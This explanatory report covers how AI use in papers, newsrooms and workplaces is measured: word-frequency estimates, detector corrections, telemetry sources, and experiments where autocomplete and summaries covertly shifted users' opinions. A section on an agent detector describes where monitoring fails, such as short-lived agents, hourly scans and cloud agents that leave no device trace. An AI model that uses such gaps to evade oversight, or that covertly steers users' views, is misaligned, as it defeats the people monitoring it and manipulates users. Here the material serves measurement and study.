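Suppose, using invented numbers, that a word appears in 2% of abstracts that people wrote alone, 12% of abstracts written with AI and 5% of this year's abstracts. If *a* is the share of this year's abstracts written with AI, then 5 = (1 − *a*) × 2 + *a* × 12, so *a* is 30%. Real studies apply the same principle to many words at once, and nobody has to decide which abstracts were written with AI.

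The 2% is the weak point because nobody can observe how often people would use the word today if ChatGPT had never existed. Researchers have to project it from older texts. The 12% can also become outdated. If authors learn to delete the word, so that it appears in only 7% of abstracts written with AI, the same observed 5% means *a* is 60%. A researcher who kept using 12% would miss half of the AI use.

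Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, tried to deal with both problems. They counted 38 such words in 207,111 astronomy papers. They took the human rate from papers submitted before 2020, and the AI rate from 392 papers whose authors said they used a language model. The 392 papers contained the words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the human rate, while neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift" were hardly more common than before. They then projected the human rate forward under three different assumptions.

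The researchers' main estimate is that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 carry a trace of AI. A different assumption could raise this to about 80%, and the estimate never fell below 36% in their tests. The excess of telltale words more than halved between 2023 and 2026, which the researchers attribute to authors avoiding words that give AI away.

The figure for biomedicine is higher. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing (2026)* estimates that 89% of open-access papers had excess AI vocabulary by the end of 2025. Earlier estimates were far lower, partly because they covered earlier years and shorter texts. According to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting? (2026)*, Kobak and colleagues found that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. The same paper cites Liang and colleagues, who estimated that language models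 had substantially modified 16.9% of the sentences in peer reviews for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. Those reviews were written within about a year of ChatGPT's release, so the share may well be higher now.

### Correcting a detector's mistakes

Another approach is to run each text through an AI detector, a program that classifies it as human or AI writing, and count the texts it flags. The raw count is misleading because detectors make mistakes in both directions. The true positive rate is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. The flagged share is therefore

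flagged = *a* × true positive rate + (1 − *a*) × false positive rate,

and solving for *a* gives

*a* = (flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

If a detector flags 20% of a company's reports, catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the estimate is

(0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = about 18%.

The estimate depends on how accurate the two rates are. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of human reports instead of 5%, the estimate drops to 12.5%. If it catches only 60% of AI texts, perhaps because people edit them before sending, the estimate rises to about 27%. Rates measured on student essays may be quite wrong for engineering reports.

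*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content (2026)* estimates that about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated text in August 2026. It also shows why the correction matters. For the years before commercial language models, when the true share must have been low, the uncorrected detector gave a substantially higher figure than the corrected estimate.

The correction hardly matters when the detector is very accurate. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed (2025)* used the commercial detector Pangram, which flagged 9.1% of recent newspaper articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. Other researchers had found that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. At these rates, it would flag about 910 of 10,000 articles, and at most eight of those would be human-written.

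The evidence is thinner for other corporate and official text. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive (2026)*, a pilot study of government documents, mentions informal analyses that extended these methods to prepared remarks on companies' earnings calls and to US federal court opinions. They found little sign of AI in companies' filings with the US securities regulator, possibly because such filings reuse a lot of text from earlier years.

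Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a detector of AI-written code on Python functions, which are short blocks of code. The human examples were functions written in 2018, before capable AI existed, plus some later ones. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and another wrote a new function from the description. The researchers applied the detector to code by about 160,000 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the US by the end of 2024. The data are now two years old, and the detector was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models.

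### Traces and declarations

Saad and Ting found that only 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025 included a declaration of language model use. For every paper with a declaration, about 66 showed traces of AI in their text.

The exact ratio is uncertain because the search may have missed some declarations. Saad and Ting checked 150 papers in which the search had found no declaration, and none had been missed. But a sample of that size can rule out only a miss rate above about 2% of papers, which is more than twice the 0.81% in which they found declarations. If the search did miss 2%, the ratio would be closer to one in 19, which is still a very large gap.

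Computer scientists declare AI use far more often than astronomers do. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research (2026)* found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of the EMNLP papers it examined. EMNLP asks authors about AI use in a checklist. Astronomers may therefore declare less largely because they aren't asked, although computer scientists may also feel less embarrassed about using AI.

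A declaration of AI use isn't always informative. The same statement appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. It covered everything a reader might expect, but it is unlikely to describe accurately what 95 different groups of authors did.

| Material | Period | Share with signs of AI | Share with a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy papers | 2025 | 54% | 0.81% |
| Open-access biomedical papers | End of 2025 | 89% | No comparison |
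| US newspaper articles | 2025 | 9.1% | Rare in a sample checked by hand |
| Web pages | August 2026 | About 25% | No comparison |
| Python functions by US developers | End of 2024 | 29% | No comparison |
| ICLR submissions | 2026 conference | No estimate | 64% |

The gap in astronomy is not a measure of rule-breaking, because journals differ in what they ask authors to declare. Nearly all the authors who declared AI use said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing. Many of those who did not declare their use may have done the same and thought it no more worth mentioning than using a spell checker.

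### Edits too small to see

All of these methods work best when AI has written a lot of the text. If an author asks ChatGPT to correct the grammar in a paragraph and it changes two verbs, the paragraph contains no more telltale words than before. Saad and Ting required at least 300 words of usable text from each paper, and even then drew their conclusions from the whole collection.

Short completions are even harder to detect. When Gmail suggests "see you on Thursday" and the Ohio worker accepts, the email contains four words that she might have typed anyway. No program, however good, can determine from those words whether she or Gmail supplied them. Text analysis is therefore a poor way to measure the use of embedded AI features such as autocomplete, and a low estimate of AI-written text in a company's emails would not show that its staff rarely accept suggestions.

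The opposite mistake is also possible. People who read a lot of AI-assisted writing may pick up its vocabulary, which would raise the human rate of a word like "intricate" without any AI use. This is one reason the projected human rate matters so much.

### Why an estimate cannot convict anyone

An employer who learns that AI helped to write 18% of the company's reports can't tell from that estimate which reports those are. Saad and Ting describe their own figure as a property of the population "rather than a verdict on any one paper".

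Flagging individual reports doesn't reliably identify who used AI. In the earlier example, the detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Out of 1,000 reports, about 176 were written with AI, and the detector flags 159 of those. It also flags 41 of the 824 that people wrote alone. If the employer disciplined everyone whose report was flagged, about one in five of them would not have used AI.

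The detector's flags are less reliable where AI use is rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 reports involved AI, the same detector would flag 18 of them along with 49 that did not, so nearly three quarters of the flags would be wrong. The 5% false positive rate is also an average over many writers. Someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could be flagged repeatedly, and the employer might mistake the repetition for proof.

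A more accurate detector reduces this risk but leaves other questions open. When Pangram labels a newspaper article "mixed", it can't show what AI did to the article, whether the reporter or an editor used it, whether that person knew the software contained AI, or whether they told a manager. Answering those questions requires a conversation with the people involved or a record of how the text was written.

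## What technical records show and miss

An employer who wants to know how a text was produced can look for records in seven places: the company network, the browser, the laptop, the sign-in system, the software employees work in, the AI provider's logs, and the accounts department's bills.

Telemetry consists of records that software, devices and networks produce automatically. Its main advantage over surveys is that it does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But most of these records exist for other purposes, such as stopping malware or billing customers, and they often leave out what an employer would need to know about AI use.

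### Network traffic

When the office worker in Ohio opens ChatGPT on a company laptop, her employer's network can record the address of the service, the time and the amount of data. Security software then compares the address with a catalog of known services. Microsoft's catalog lists more than 31,000 applications, according to Canale and Soulis, and its software can't discover an application that isn't in it.

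The network record shows a connection but not which program on the laptop opened it. An approved application and a script an employee wrote at home therefore look the same if both connect to the same AI company. Laptops also spend much of their time away from the office network, and a model that runs on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic.

An employer that inspects the contents of its traffic can learn more, such as whether someone is using a personal account or a company one. Netskope, which sells this kind of inspection, publishes totals for a subset of its customers. Its latest global figures show that the share of people at the median organization who used AI applications each week rose from 34% to 59% between June 2025 and July 2026. Of those who used AI, 56% used only applications their organization managed, 30% used only personal ones, and 14% used both.

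Netskope found that 44% of AI users still used personal applications, compared with 47% in its earlier report and 78% a year before that. The decline slowed a great deal, and according to Netskope it stopped around March 2026 and has since reversed slightly. The share using both personal and official applications rose from 9% in the earlier report to 14%, so some people seem to have added the official tool without giving up their own.

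These figures are better evidence of a trend than of how common personal accounts are in general. Netskope's customers pay for monitoring, so they may be stricter than other employers, and the group of customers may have changed between reports. Employers may also have approved some of the personal accounts.

The number of prompts is harder to interpret. It rose from 1,498 to 4,731 a week at the median organization, an increase Netskope attributes mainly to AI agents. An agent may send a model dozens of requests to carry out one instruction from a person, so people did not necessarily ask for three times as much. Canzanese (2026) adds in *Beyond Shadow AI* that 75% of organizations now use Claude Code, a programming agent that hardly any of them used a year earlier. A company of 5,000 people counts toward the 75% even if only one programmer there uses it.

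### Why embedded features are hardest to see

Suppose the Ohio worker goes back to Gmail and keeps a suggested sentence ending. Her browser was already exchanging data with Google for the email itself. It also sends Google the words she types, a model on Google's servers may generate the ending, and the suggestion comes back the same way. Her employer's network record correctly shows someone using an approved email program.

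A smaller supplier may not have its own model, so its servers might pass her text to another company's model and send her the answer. That exchange between the two companies happens outside the office network, so even a perfect record of the network would not include it.

Netskope has tried to count both kinds of use among some of its European customers. Between March 2025 and March 2026, 64% of users used AI applications directly and 95% used applications with AI features. The difference gives some idea of how much use researchers could miss by counting only chatbots. But the 95% includes people who never used the AI features, such as someone who joins a video call and leaves the transcription off. It is therefore at best an upper limit on how many people used such a feature, and it doesn't support Netskope's description of "most users relying on AI-powered features".

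The browser is a better place to look for embedded features because they usually have to appear on the screen. An employer can install a browser extension (a small add-on program) that detects when someone presses a "summarize" button. Obsidian Security's *Shadow AI isn't just new tools* (2026) reports that such an extension recorded 69,749 interactions with embedded AI features in 30 days. The company, which sells the extension, points out that network tools can show that an AI tool exists but not when someone uses an AI feature inside an approved application.

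The number is almost impossible to interpret, because Obsidian doesn't report how many customers or users it covers, or the total of their other activity. It equals about 2,325 interactions a day. That could reflect regular use by 1,000 workers, averaging about 70 interactions each in the month, or more than two a day. It could also reflect rare use by 100,000 workers, averaging less than one each in the month.

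Obsidian also doesn't say whether an interaction means seeing an AI output, asking for one or keeping one. It writes that most of the interactions would have gone unnoticed without its extension, but it reports no test of what its customers' other tools would have detected.

A browser extension can record only what happens in the browser where the employer installed it, so it misses AI use in desktop programs and on personal phones. It also has to detect the AI feature on the page, so the recorded count could fall suddenly if the supplier redesigns that page.

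### Detecting agents on a laptop

Monitoring software on a laptop can list the installed programs and show which are running and what they connect to. It also works outside the office and can find AI models that run on the laptop itself. Such models are no longer rare, since 41% of the organizations in Netskope's global data use Ollama, a program for running them.

Embedded features often leave no separate trace in the laptop's record either, because it shows that the word processor is running but not which buttons someone pressed. One exception is the AI assistant inside a code editor, which ran as a separate program on the computer that Canale and Soulis tested.

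In a November 2026 study, Canale and Soulis examined whether an employer can find unapproved agents on Windows computers. Agents run commands and use the internet, but so do many everyday programming tools. Their program, Agent Detector, looks for this behavior and also checks for connections to known AI services. It shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one laptop with 12 artificial agents, which were short scripts that imitated an agent's connections and commands without getting any work done. For comparison, they used nine ordinary programs, including three "behavioural twins", which were copies of the agents' scripts that connected to a service with no AI. Three further programs were AI components that were not agents, such as a script that contacted a model but had no tools. Canale and Soulis ran every test five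 times and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods.

| Method | Agents found in most runs, out of 12 | Ordinary programs wrongly flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for the names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Looking for agent-like behavior in common script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Looking for agent-like behavior in any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both methods that relied on behavior alone flagged all three twins. This was almost inevitable, because a twin does exactly what the agent does and differs only in whom it contacts. Searching for product names failed because the artificial agents had none, but it would work better with commercial agents. Agent Detector also found the three AI components.

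The perfect score overstates how well the detector works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. With only 12 agents tested, the true detection rate for agents like these could be as low as 74%. Two of the 12 turned up in only three of the five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the tests with administrator rights, which is closer to how a company would run the detector, it found 11. They had also corrected the detector after it failed some of the same tests, so those tests could not show how it would handle an unfamiliar case.

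The main tests differed from ordinary use most in their timing. The detector scanned the laptop within seconds of an agent starting, whereas in a company it would scan once an hour. Canale and Soulis also tested an agent that connected only now and then, scanning at 40 random moments while it was working, and found it 15 times. Some AI companies share internet addresses with unrelated websites, and the laptop stores the name that belongs to such an address for only a few minutes. When agents kept a connection to these companies open for six minutes, the detector could no longer identify the service after the first five. An hourly scan would usually miss these agents.

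The detector also missed all three agents in separate tests of its known limits. One agent had finished its work in five seconds, before the scan began.

An employer could therefore use a program like this to find agents that people run openly and often, but an empty report would not prove that nobody runs agents. The employer also could not learn what an agent was for, because the detector is designed not to read prompts or documents.

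### Agents that act through a person's accounts

Some agents do almost nothing on the user's laptop. A personal agent may run on its provider's servers and read or send email through accounts the user has connected. Canale and Soulis's study excludes agents that run entirely in the cloud because they leave no traces on the device.

Connecting a personal agent to a work account often requires a permission grant. When the Ohio worker signs in to her work account and agrees to let the agent read her mail, her employer's sign-in system can record which application she approved, when she approved it, and what data it may access. This record can be the clearest trace of a personal agent, but it doesn't show how the agent used its access. The grant would look the same whether the agent opened one message a month or all of them every morning.

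If an AI agent sends an email from a user's account, the email program may record the user as the sender. A colleague who receives the email can't tell which of them wrote it, and an administrator who checks the log may not be able to either. The opposite confusion is also possible. In an early run of Canale and Soulis's experiments, the detector attributed a component to the AI coding agent running the experiments instead of to the test it belonged to. The attribution was technically correct, because the coding agent had started the component.

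Sign-in records reveal little about the use of embedded features. Gmail already has access to the worker's mail, so she grants no new permission when it starts suggesting sentences. The records also omit the personal ChatGPT account she pasted her report into, because she did not sign in through her employer's system.

### Logs kept by the supplier

The companies that supply the software have the best records of embedded features. Microsoft keeps an audit log of Copilot that customers can search, and it is far more detailed than any network record. Each entry shows who used Copilot, when, in which program, and which files it read to produce its answer. The log also distinguishes text that Copilot drafted directly in a Word document from requests that someone typed in the pane beside it.

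The Microsoft log identifies each prompt and response by a number. Microsoft says it doesn't include the full text of conversations with agents, although a separate product is designed to retrieve it. From a log of this kind, West Midlands Police could have learned that someone had used Copilot before the paper about Maccabi Tel Aviv was written, but they would have needed the text to establish that the invented match came from Copilot.

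The log's coverage also depends on what the customer pays for. Microsoft includes its own AI products in the standard log but charges per record to log AI applications from other companies. An employer that doesn't pay extra could search the log, find only Microsoft's AI products and wrongly conclude that its staff use no others.

A typical entry pairs a prompt with a response, which suits features people ask for better than suggestions that appear by themselves. The common fields that Microsoft describes don't record whether the person kept the result. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub does record this for its coding assistant, also called Copilot. GitHub's *Reconciling Copilot usage metrics across dashboards, APIs, and reports* defines the acceptance rate as the number of code suggestions accepted divided by the number generated. If the assistant generates 2,000 suggestions and programmers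 accept 600, the rate is 30%. A suggestion that a programmer accepts and deletes a minute later still counts toward the 600.

Suppliers' records can also miss some of their own users. GitHub used to build its Copilot reports from records sent by each programmer's editor, and the network or the programmer's settings could block those records. Someone who used Copilot daily, on a plan their employer paid for, could therefore be missing from the report. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now include more of your active users* (2026) announced in June that the reports would add people whose activity GitHub's servers had recorded. It gives the example of a company whose count of daily users rises from 1,000 to 1,050. GitHub initially knew that the extra 50 had been active, but not which features they had used.

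The missing people are unlikely to be a random sample. If a bank restricts what its computers send out, the report might omit most of its programmers but none of a start-up's, which would make the bank look slow to adopt AI. A manager who compared May with July might also see a rise in use that came entirely from the change in counting.

Two of GitHub's reports on Copilot use can show different figures because the dashboard covers the last 28 days, the data files cover one day at a time, and figures for recent days can take three days to fill in. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* also lists chat on GitHub's website and activity in its phone app as excluded from the data.

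### Spending

A bill is hard to dispute, but it usually shows what a company has bought, not what its staff do. A company that pays for 500 Copilot subscriptions knows that 500 people have access, but not how many of them use it. Free chatbots produce no bill, and a feature that comes with the email program isn't listed separately on the invoice.

Bills are more useful as a check on other records. If the company pays for 500 subscriptions and the usage report shows 300 active users, either 200 people don't use Copilot or some of their records are missing. Talking to a few of them would probably be enough to find out which.

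| Record | What it contains | Can it separate an embedded feature from ordinary use of the program? | Does it show purpose or consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Address of the service, time, amount of data | Rarely | Purpose only if the employer inspects the contents; no consequence |
| Browser | Pages visited and, with an extension, what people do on them | Yes, for features that the extension recognizes | Sometimes purpose; no consequence |
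| Device | Programs installed and running, and their connections | Only if the feature runs as a separate program | Neither |
| Sign-ins and permissions | Accounts, applications and the data they may reach | Rarely | Neither, only what an application may do |
| Audit log of the host software | Person, time, program and files read | Yes, if the supplier records the feature | The files hint at purpose; no consequence |
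| AI provider's logs | Requests and responses, sometimes acceptances | For its own products, but a request from another supplier's software may show only that supplier | Often purpose; no consequence |
| Spending | Subscriptions and charges | Only if the feature has its own price | Neither |

The last column has no "yes" for consequence because consequences usually occur later and elsewhere. In Birmingham, the consequence came when a safety group read a police paper, which a Copilot log would not record.

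### Browsing panels and provider studies

Researchers without access to an employer's records can use a panel of people who let a company track their browsing, as Pew did in its study of search summaries. The measurement company Comscore has a much larger panel and gives households incentives, such as free software, to install a tracking program. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used Comscore's records of more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024.

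The panel records the address, time and duration of each website visit. Its records begin well before ChatGPT's release, so Blank and colleagues could compare what a household did before and after it started using the chatbot. A chatbot company can't make this comparison because it has data on people only while they are using its product.

The panel contains no conversations, so Blank and colleagues used the websites people visited in the 30 minutes surrounding their ChatGPT use to infer its purpose. They concluded that households mostly used ChatGPT alongside productive activities such as education and looking for work. The inference is reasonable for thousands of households together but weak for any single visit. Someone who reads a job advertisement and then opens ChatGPT may want help with an application or with something unrelated, such as a recipe.

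The panel also has large gaps. It covers home computers but not phones or workplaces. Comscore discards visits shorter than three seconds, and its records identify a household's computer, not the person using it. A web address doesn't show whether a suggestion or an AI summary appeared, so Pew also had to retrieve the pages.

AI companies can see the conversations themselves. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used data from OpenAI to study the use of Codex, the company's agent for programming and other work. OpenAI employed or paid all of the researchers. Automated classifiers sorted the requests, so the researchers did not have to read anyone's messages.

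One comparison of Codex with ChatGPT measured the share of active users who had used Codex in the previous 28 days and Codex's share of output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. Among people with individual accounts, fewer than 1% had used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the tokens. Among people with business accounts, 17.3% had used it, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens. The same records can therefore be used to argue that agents are still a niche product or that they have taken over office work, depending on whether one counts users or tokens.

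OpenAI's data cover only its own products, so a worker who switches from ChatGPT to a competitor appears to have stopped using AI. The type of account does not reliably show where someone was working or whether an employer had approved the AI use. The Ohio worker's pasted report would appear under individual accounts, mixed in with personal use. The classifiers sort people by what they ask for, and in a small check they identified over 90% of OpenAI engineers as developers. But those engineers may be easier to recognize than a shop manager who occasionally repairs a spreadsheet.

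### One office, three totals

Suppose an office has 100 workers. In one week, 40 of them use a chatbot, 30 on office computers and 10 only on their phones. Eighty workers keep at least one suggestion from their email program. Thirty-five do both, so 85 people use AI in all. These numbers are invented, but real records contain all the errors described below.

Everyone answers a survey question about whether they used AI that week. Of the 40 chatbot users, 34 say yes and six choose not to disclose their use. Another 45 people used only the email suggestions, and 12 of them consider these AI and say yes, so the survey count is 46 users.

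The network record shows 34 people visiting a chatbot, but only 30 used it. The other four opened the page and left without asking anything. Eighty people kept email suggestions, but the supplier's log shows only 75 because the records for the other five never arrived.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | People who say they used AI | 46 |
| Network record | People who visited a chatbot on an office computer | 34 |
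| Email supplier's log | People who kept a suggestion | 75 |
| What happened | People who used a chatbot or kept a suggestion | 85 |

Many people appear in both the network record and the supplier's log, so adding the two counts gives 109 users in an office of 100. If the employer can match the names, it might find 80 different people. The five users still missing could be two who used a chatbot only on their phones and kept no suggestions, and three whose email records were lost and who used no chatbot at the office.

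Agreement between sources can mislead the employer too. If the survey had covered only chatbots, it would have counted 34 users, the same number as the network record. The employer might reasonably take the match as confirmation, although 40 people had used a chatbot. The survey would have missed six who kept quiet, while the network record missed ten who used their phones and included four who had only looked.

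## When unnoticed features change decisions and documents

A log may show that someone kept an AI suggestion. Finding out whether that use was consequential, meaning that it changed something that matters, requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

Gmail's suggestion had no consequence if the office worker in Ohio would have typed "see you on Thursday" anyway. But a routine-looking search can matter, for example if the search summary leads her to misread a regulation and her company files the wrong form. Consequences can also be good, as when a summary alerts her to a deadline she would have missed.

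Laws that sort AI by risk mostly do so by its purpose rather than its effects. The EU's AI Act treats software for screening job applicants as high-risk, whether or not recruiters follow its recommendations. This makes sense for lawmakers, who have to classify a product before anyone knows its effects. But sentence completion in a recruiter's email program has no such purpose, even if it makes her write a less enthusiastic reference than she intended.

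Such small features could matter because, although each effect is slight, many people are exposed and they don't correct for an influence they don't notice. To shift average opinion, the effects also have to point in the same direction. If a summary made half its readers a little more favorable to a policy and the other half a little less, some people would be misled but average opinion wouldn't change.

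Wide exposure is the easiest part to establish. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded the browsing of American Chrome users in January and February 2026 and found that about 42% of the users' Google searches triggered an AI Overview.

### The autocomplete experiments

The best evidence that autocomplete can change what people think comes from two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total and extended *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail.

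In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. A control group wrote without help. Another group saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which the researchers had told to favor standardized tests. Each suggestion was about 24 words long, and people could accept it by pressing the tab key. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion of standardized testing and answered questions on unrelated topics, which the researchers included to disguise the study's purpose.

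People who wrote with the slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of the scale's full range. This average difference could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a minority moved a lot.

The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list. The list contained the AI's arguments too, so the extra effect probably came from seeing them while writing, not just from learning something new.

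About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. This result is less certain than the main one because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who refused may have already differed from the control group. However, people who rejected arguments for standardized testing probably liked it less than average, which would have made a shift toward it harder to detect.

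The other experiment measured opinions twice, with the first survey weeks before the writing task. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 made the suggestions. In an example from Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Participants' opinions again moved toward the AI's side, while the control group's opinions did not change.

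Few people seem to have noticed. Three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores, and most disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The first answer is weaker evidence, since someone can notice that an argument is one-sided and still find it reasonable.

The researchers expected a warning to help, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. They told some participants before the task that the AI was biased and told others right after it. Neither warning reduced the shift, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

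Nobody knows why the warnings failed, and the experiments were not designed to find out. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each biased suggestion. A more basic difficulty is that a person who learns that the software favors one side still doesn't know what she would have thought without it, so she can't tell how much to correct her view. If she has just written 100 words in favor of a position, she may also have persuaded herself of it.

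The experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so they can't show whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use. A 24-word argument about the death penalty is also very different from the four words Gmail adds to a routine email. The result applies best to tools that suggest whole sentences on subjects the writer has an opinion about.

### How a rejected suggestion can still matter

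Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer an explanation of how suggestions can influence people who don't accept them. They asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that argued for one side. They replayed each session on screen straight afterwards and asked the writer to explain what had happened.

Suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. Writers then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out their own view. One said that topics such as misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the AI. Two writers who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments, so its suggestions still determined their subject.

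The writers felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything. One said they had not been influenced, since they had rejected some suggestions. But writers could choose only among the ideas that appeared on the screen, and when they edited an accepted sentence, they often changed the wording but kept the idea.

Bhat and colleagues analyzed 1,291 writing sessions. Topics that appeared in the AI's suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after allowing for text that people had accepted directly. On average, people took about 31% of their essay from the AI but finished only 7.5% faster than people writing alone, because reading and judging the suggestions took up most of the time they saved by accepting them.

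### Summaries in search and shopping

People do less with a summary than with autocomplete, since they only read it. In the experiment where some people failed to notice the summary, Xu and colleagues also measured how much the summaries changed opinions. Each summary described only the benefits or only the harms of something such as raw milk. The 12 search results on the page were balanced, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. The summaries contained only information from those results, so any effect came from selection and emphasis.

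Compared with no summary, a summary of benefits made opinions 0.38 points more favorable on a six-point scale, and a summary of harms made them 0.40 points less favorable. Summaries of harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Summaries affected opinions more at the top of the page than in the middle, but this difference was clear only for summaries of harms.

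These effects are modest, and participants could not click on any of the results, as someone who really wanted to know whether raw milk is safe might have done. But people often don't click when they can. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed browsing records and found that people clicked on a result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They very rarely opened the sources the overview cited. The citations may still reassure them, since *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links increased trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong.

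Reading the original material does seem to protect people. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people imagined buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and a third time after reading the other. The summary moved ratings toward its verdict by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Summaries had much more effect when people read them before the reviews, while reviews had about the same effect in either order. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided with the reviews.

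Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful each had been. The summary changed their rating more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases, but they ranked it above the reviews in 15.6% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much summaries influence them.

This is plausible, but helpfulness is different from influence. Suppose someone reads a glowing summary and raises her rating by a point, then reads four glowing reviews and leaves the rating alone. By this measure, only the summary influenced her, but she might reasonably say that the reviews helped more because they gave her reason to believe the summary. The researchers also had not planned this analysis in advance, and their percentages are not quite consistent. They give the same 28% for cases in which people ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had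 influenced them more. If both figures were right, almost nobody would have ranked a more influential summary first. The finding that summaries were more influential about twice as often as people recognized is best treated as a rough estimate.

### Biases that nobody planted

In all these experiments, researchers chose the slant of the software's output. Williams-Ceci and colleagues instructed the model to argue for a position, and Wang and colleagues rewrote Amazon's summaries by hand to make them clearly positive or negative. An ordinary product might have no slant. The participants were also writing or shopping on a researcher's instructions, and perhaps cared less about the task than they would about a letter to a client.

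*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this objection. The researchers had 123 students write career plans for people described in short biographies, which were identical except for the person's name and pronouns. They measured the share of sentences that described independent or goal-directed behavior. Among students who wrote alone, that share was about 12 percentage points higher in plans for men. The gap doubled to 24 points among students whose assistant was instructed to follow gender stereotypes. Among those whose assistant was instructed to go by experience and skills, the gap was only 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Each group had only about 20 essays per gender, but a well-configured assistant may have made students fairer than they were alone.

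So the outcome depends on whether ordinary products have a slant. Several studies have found one without deliberately introducing it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. The edits still tended to shift the posts in a particular direction, for example toward gun control and against atheism. The researchers used a balanced sample of posts for and against each position, so making every post more forceful should not have produced this result.

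Other slants are less political. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with extensive AI use shifted from taking a side to being neutral. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) describes an experiment in which autocomplete led Indian participants to adopt American writing patterns. The Indian participants accepted 25% of suggestions, while the Americans accepted 19%.

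Summaries can also change the tone of the original. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) tested four models' summaries of 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 media interviews. Each text was classified as positive, negative or neutral, and in about 22% of cases the summary's category differed from the original's. The four models are old and mostly small. Another model did the classifying, so some of the changes may be classification errors.

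The same research group also tested whether such changes affect buying. UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, says that customers are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary than after reading the original review. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that 70 participants said they would buy in 84% of cases after reading summaries and 52% after reading reviews. That is an increase of 32 percentage points, or about 62%, rather than 32%. But the researchers had selected reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions, and nobody spent any money, so neither number predicts real sales.

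Zhai and Ching (2026) studied Amazon's own AI summaries of customer reviews and found that they give too much weight to fake reviews. Fake reviews tend to resemble each other, and the software looks for themes that many reviews share. Another version of the paper, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, adds that sellers who manipulated reviews rose further in the sales rankings than their competitors after Amazon introduced the summaries. The researchers had to infer which products had fake reviews, and those sellers may have been doing other things to raise sales. If the summaries caused that rise, they affected what people bought without anybody at Amazon intending it.

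Agarwal and Sen avoided the problem of artificial tasks by running a field experiment. They had 1,065 people install a browser extension and search as usual for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and closed the gap on the page. On searches that would have triggered an overview, this group clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.38 among people who saw Google's normal page. The overviews reduced clicks by about 38%.

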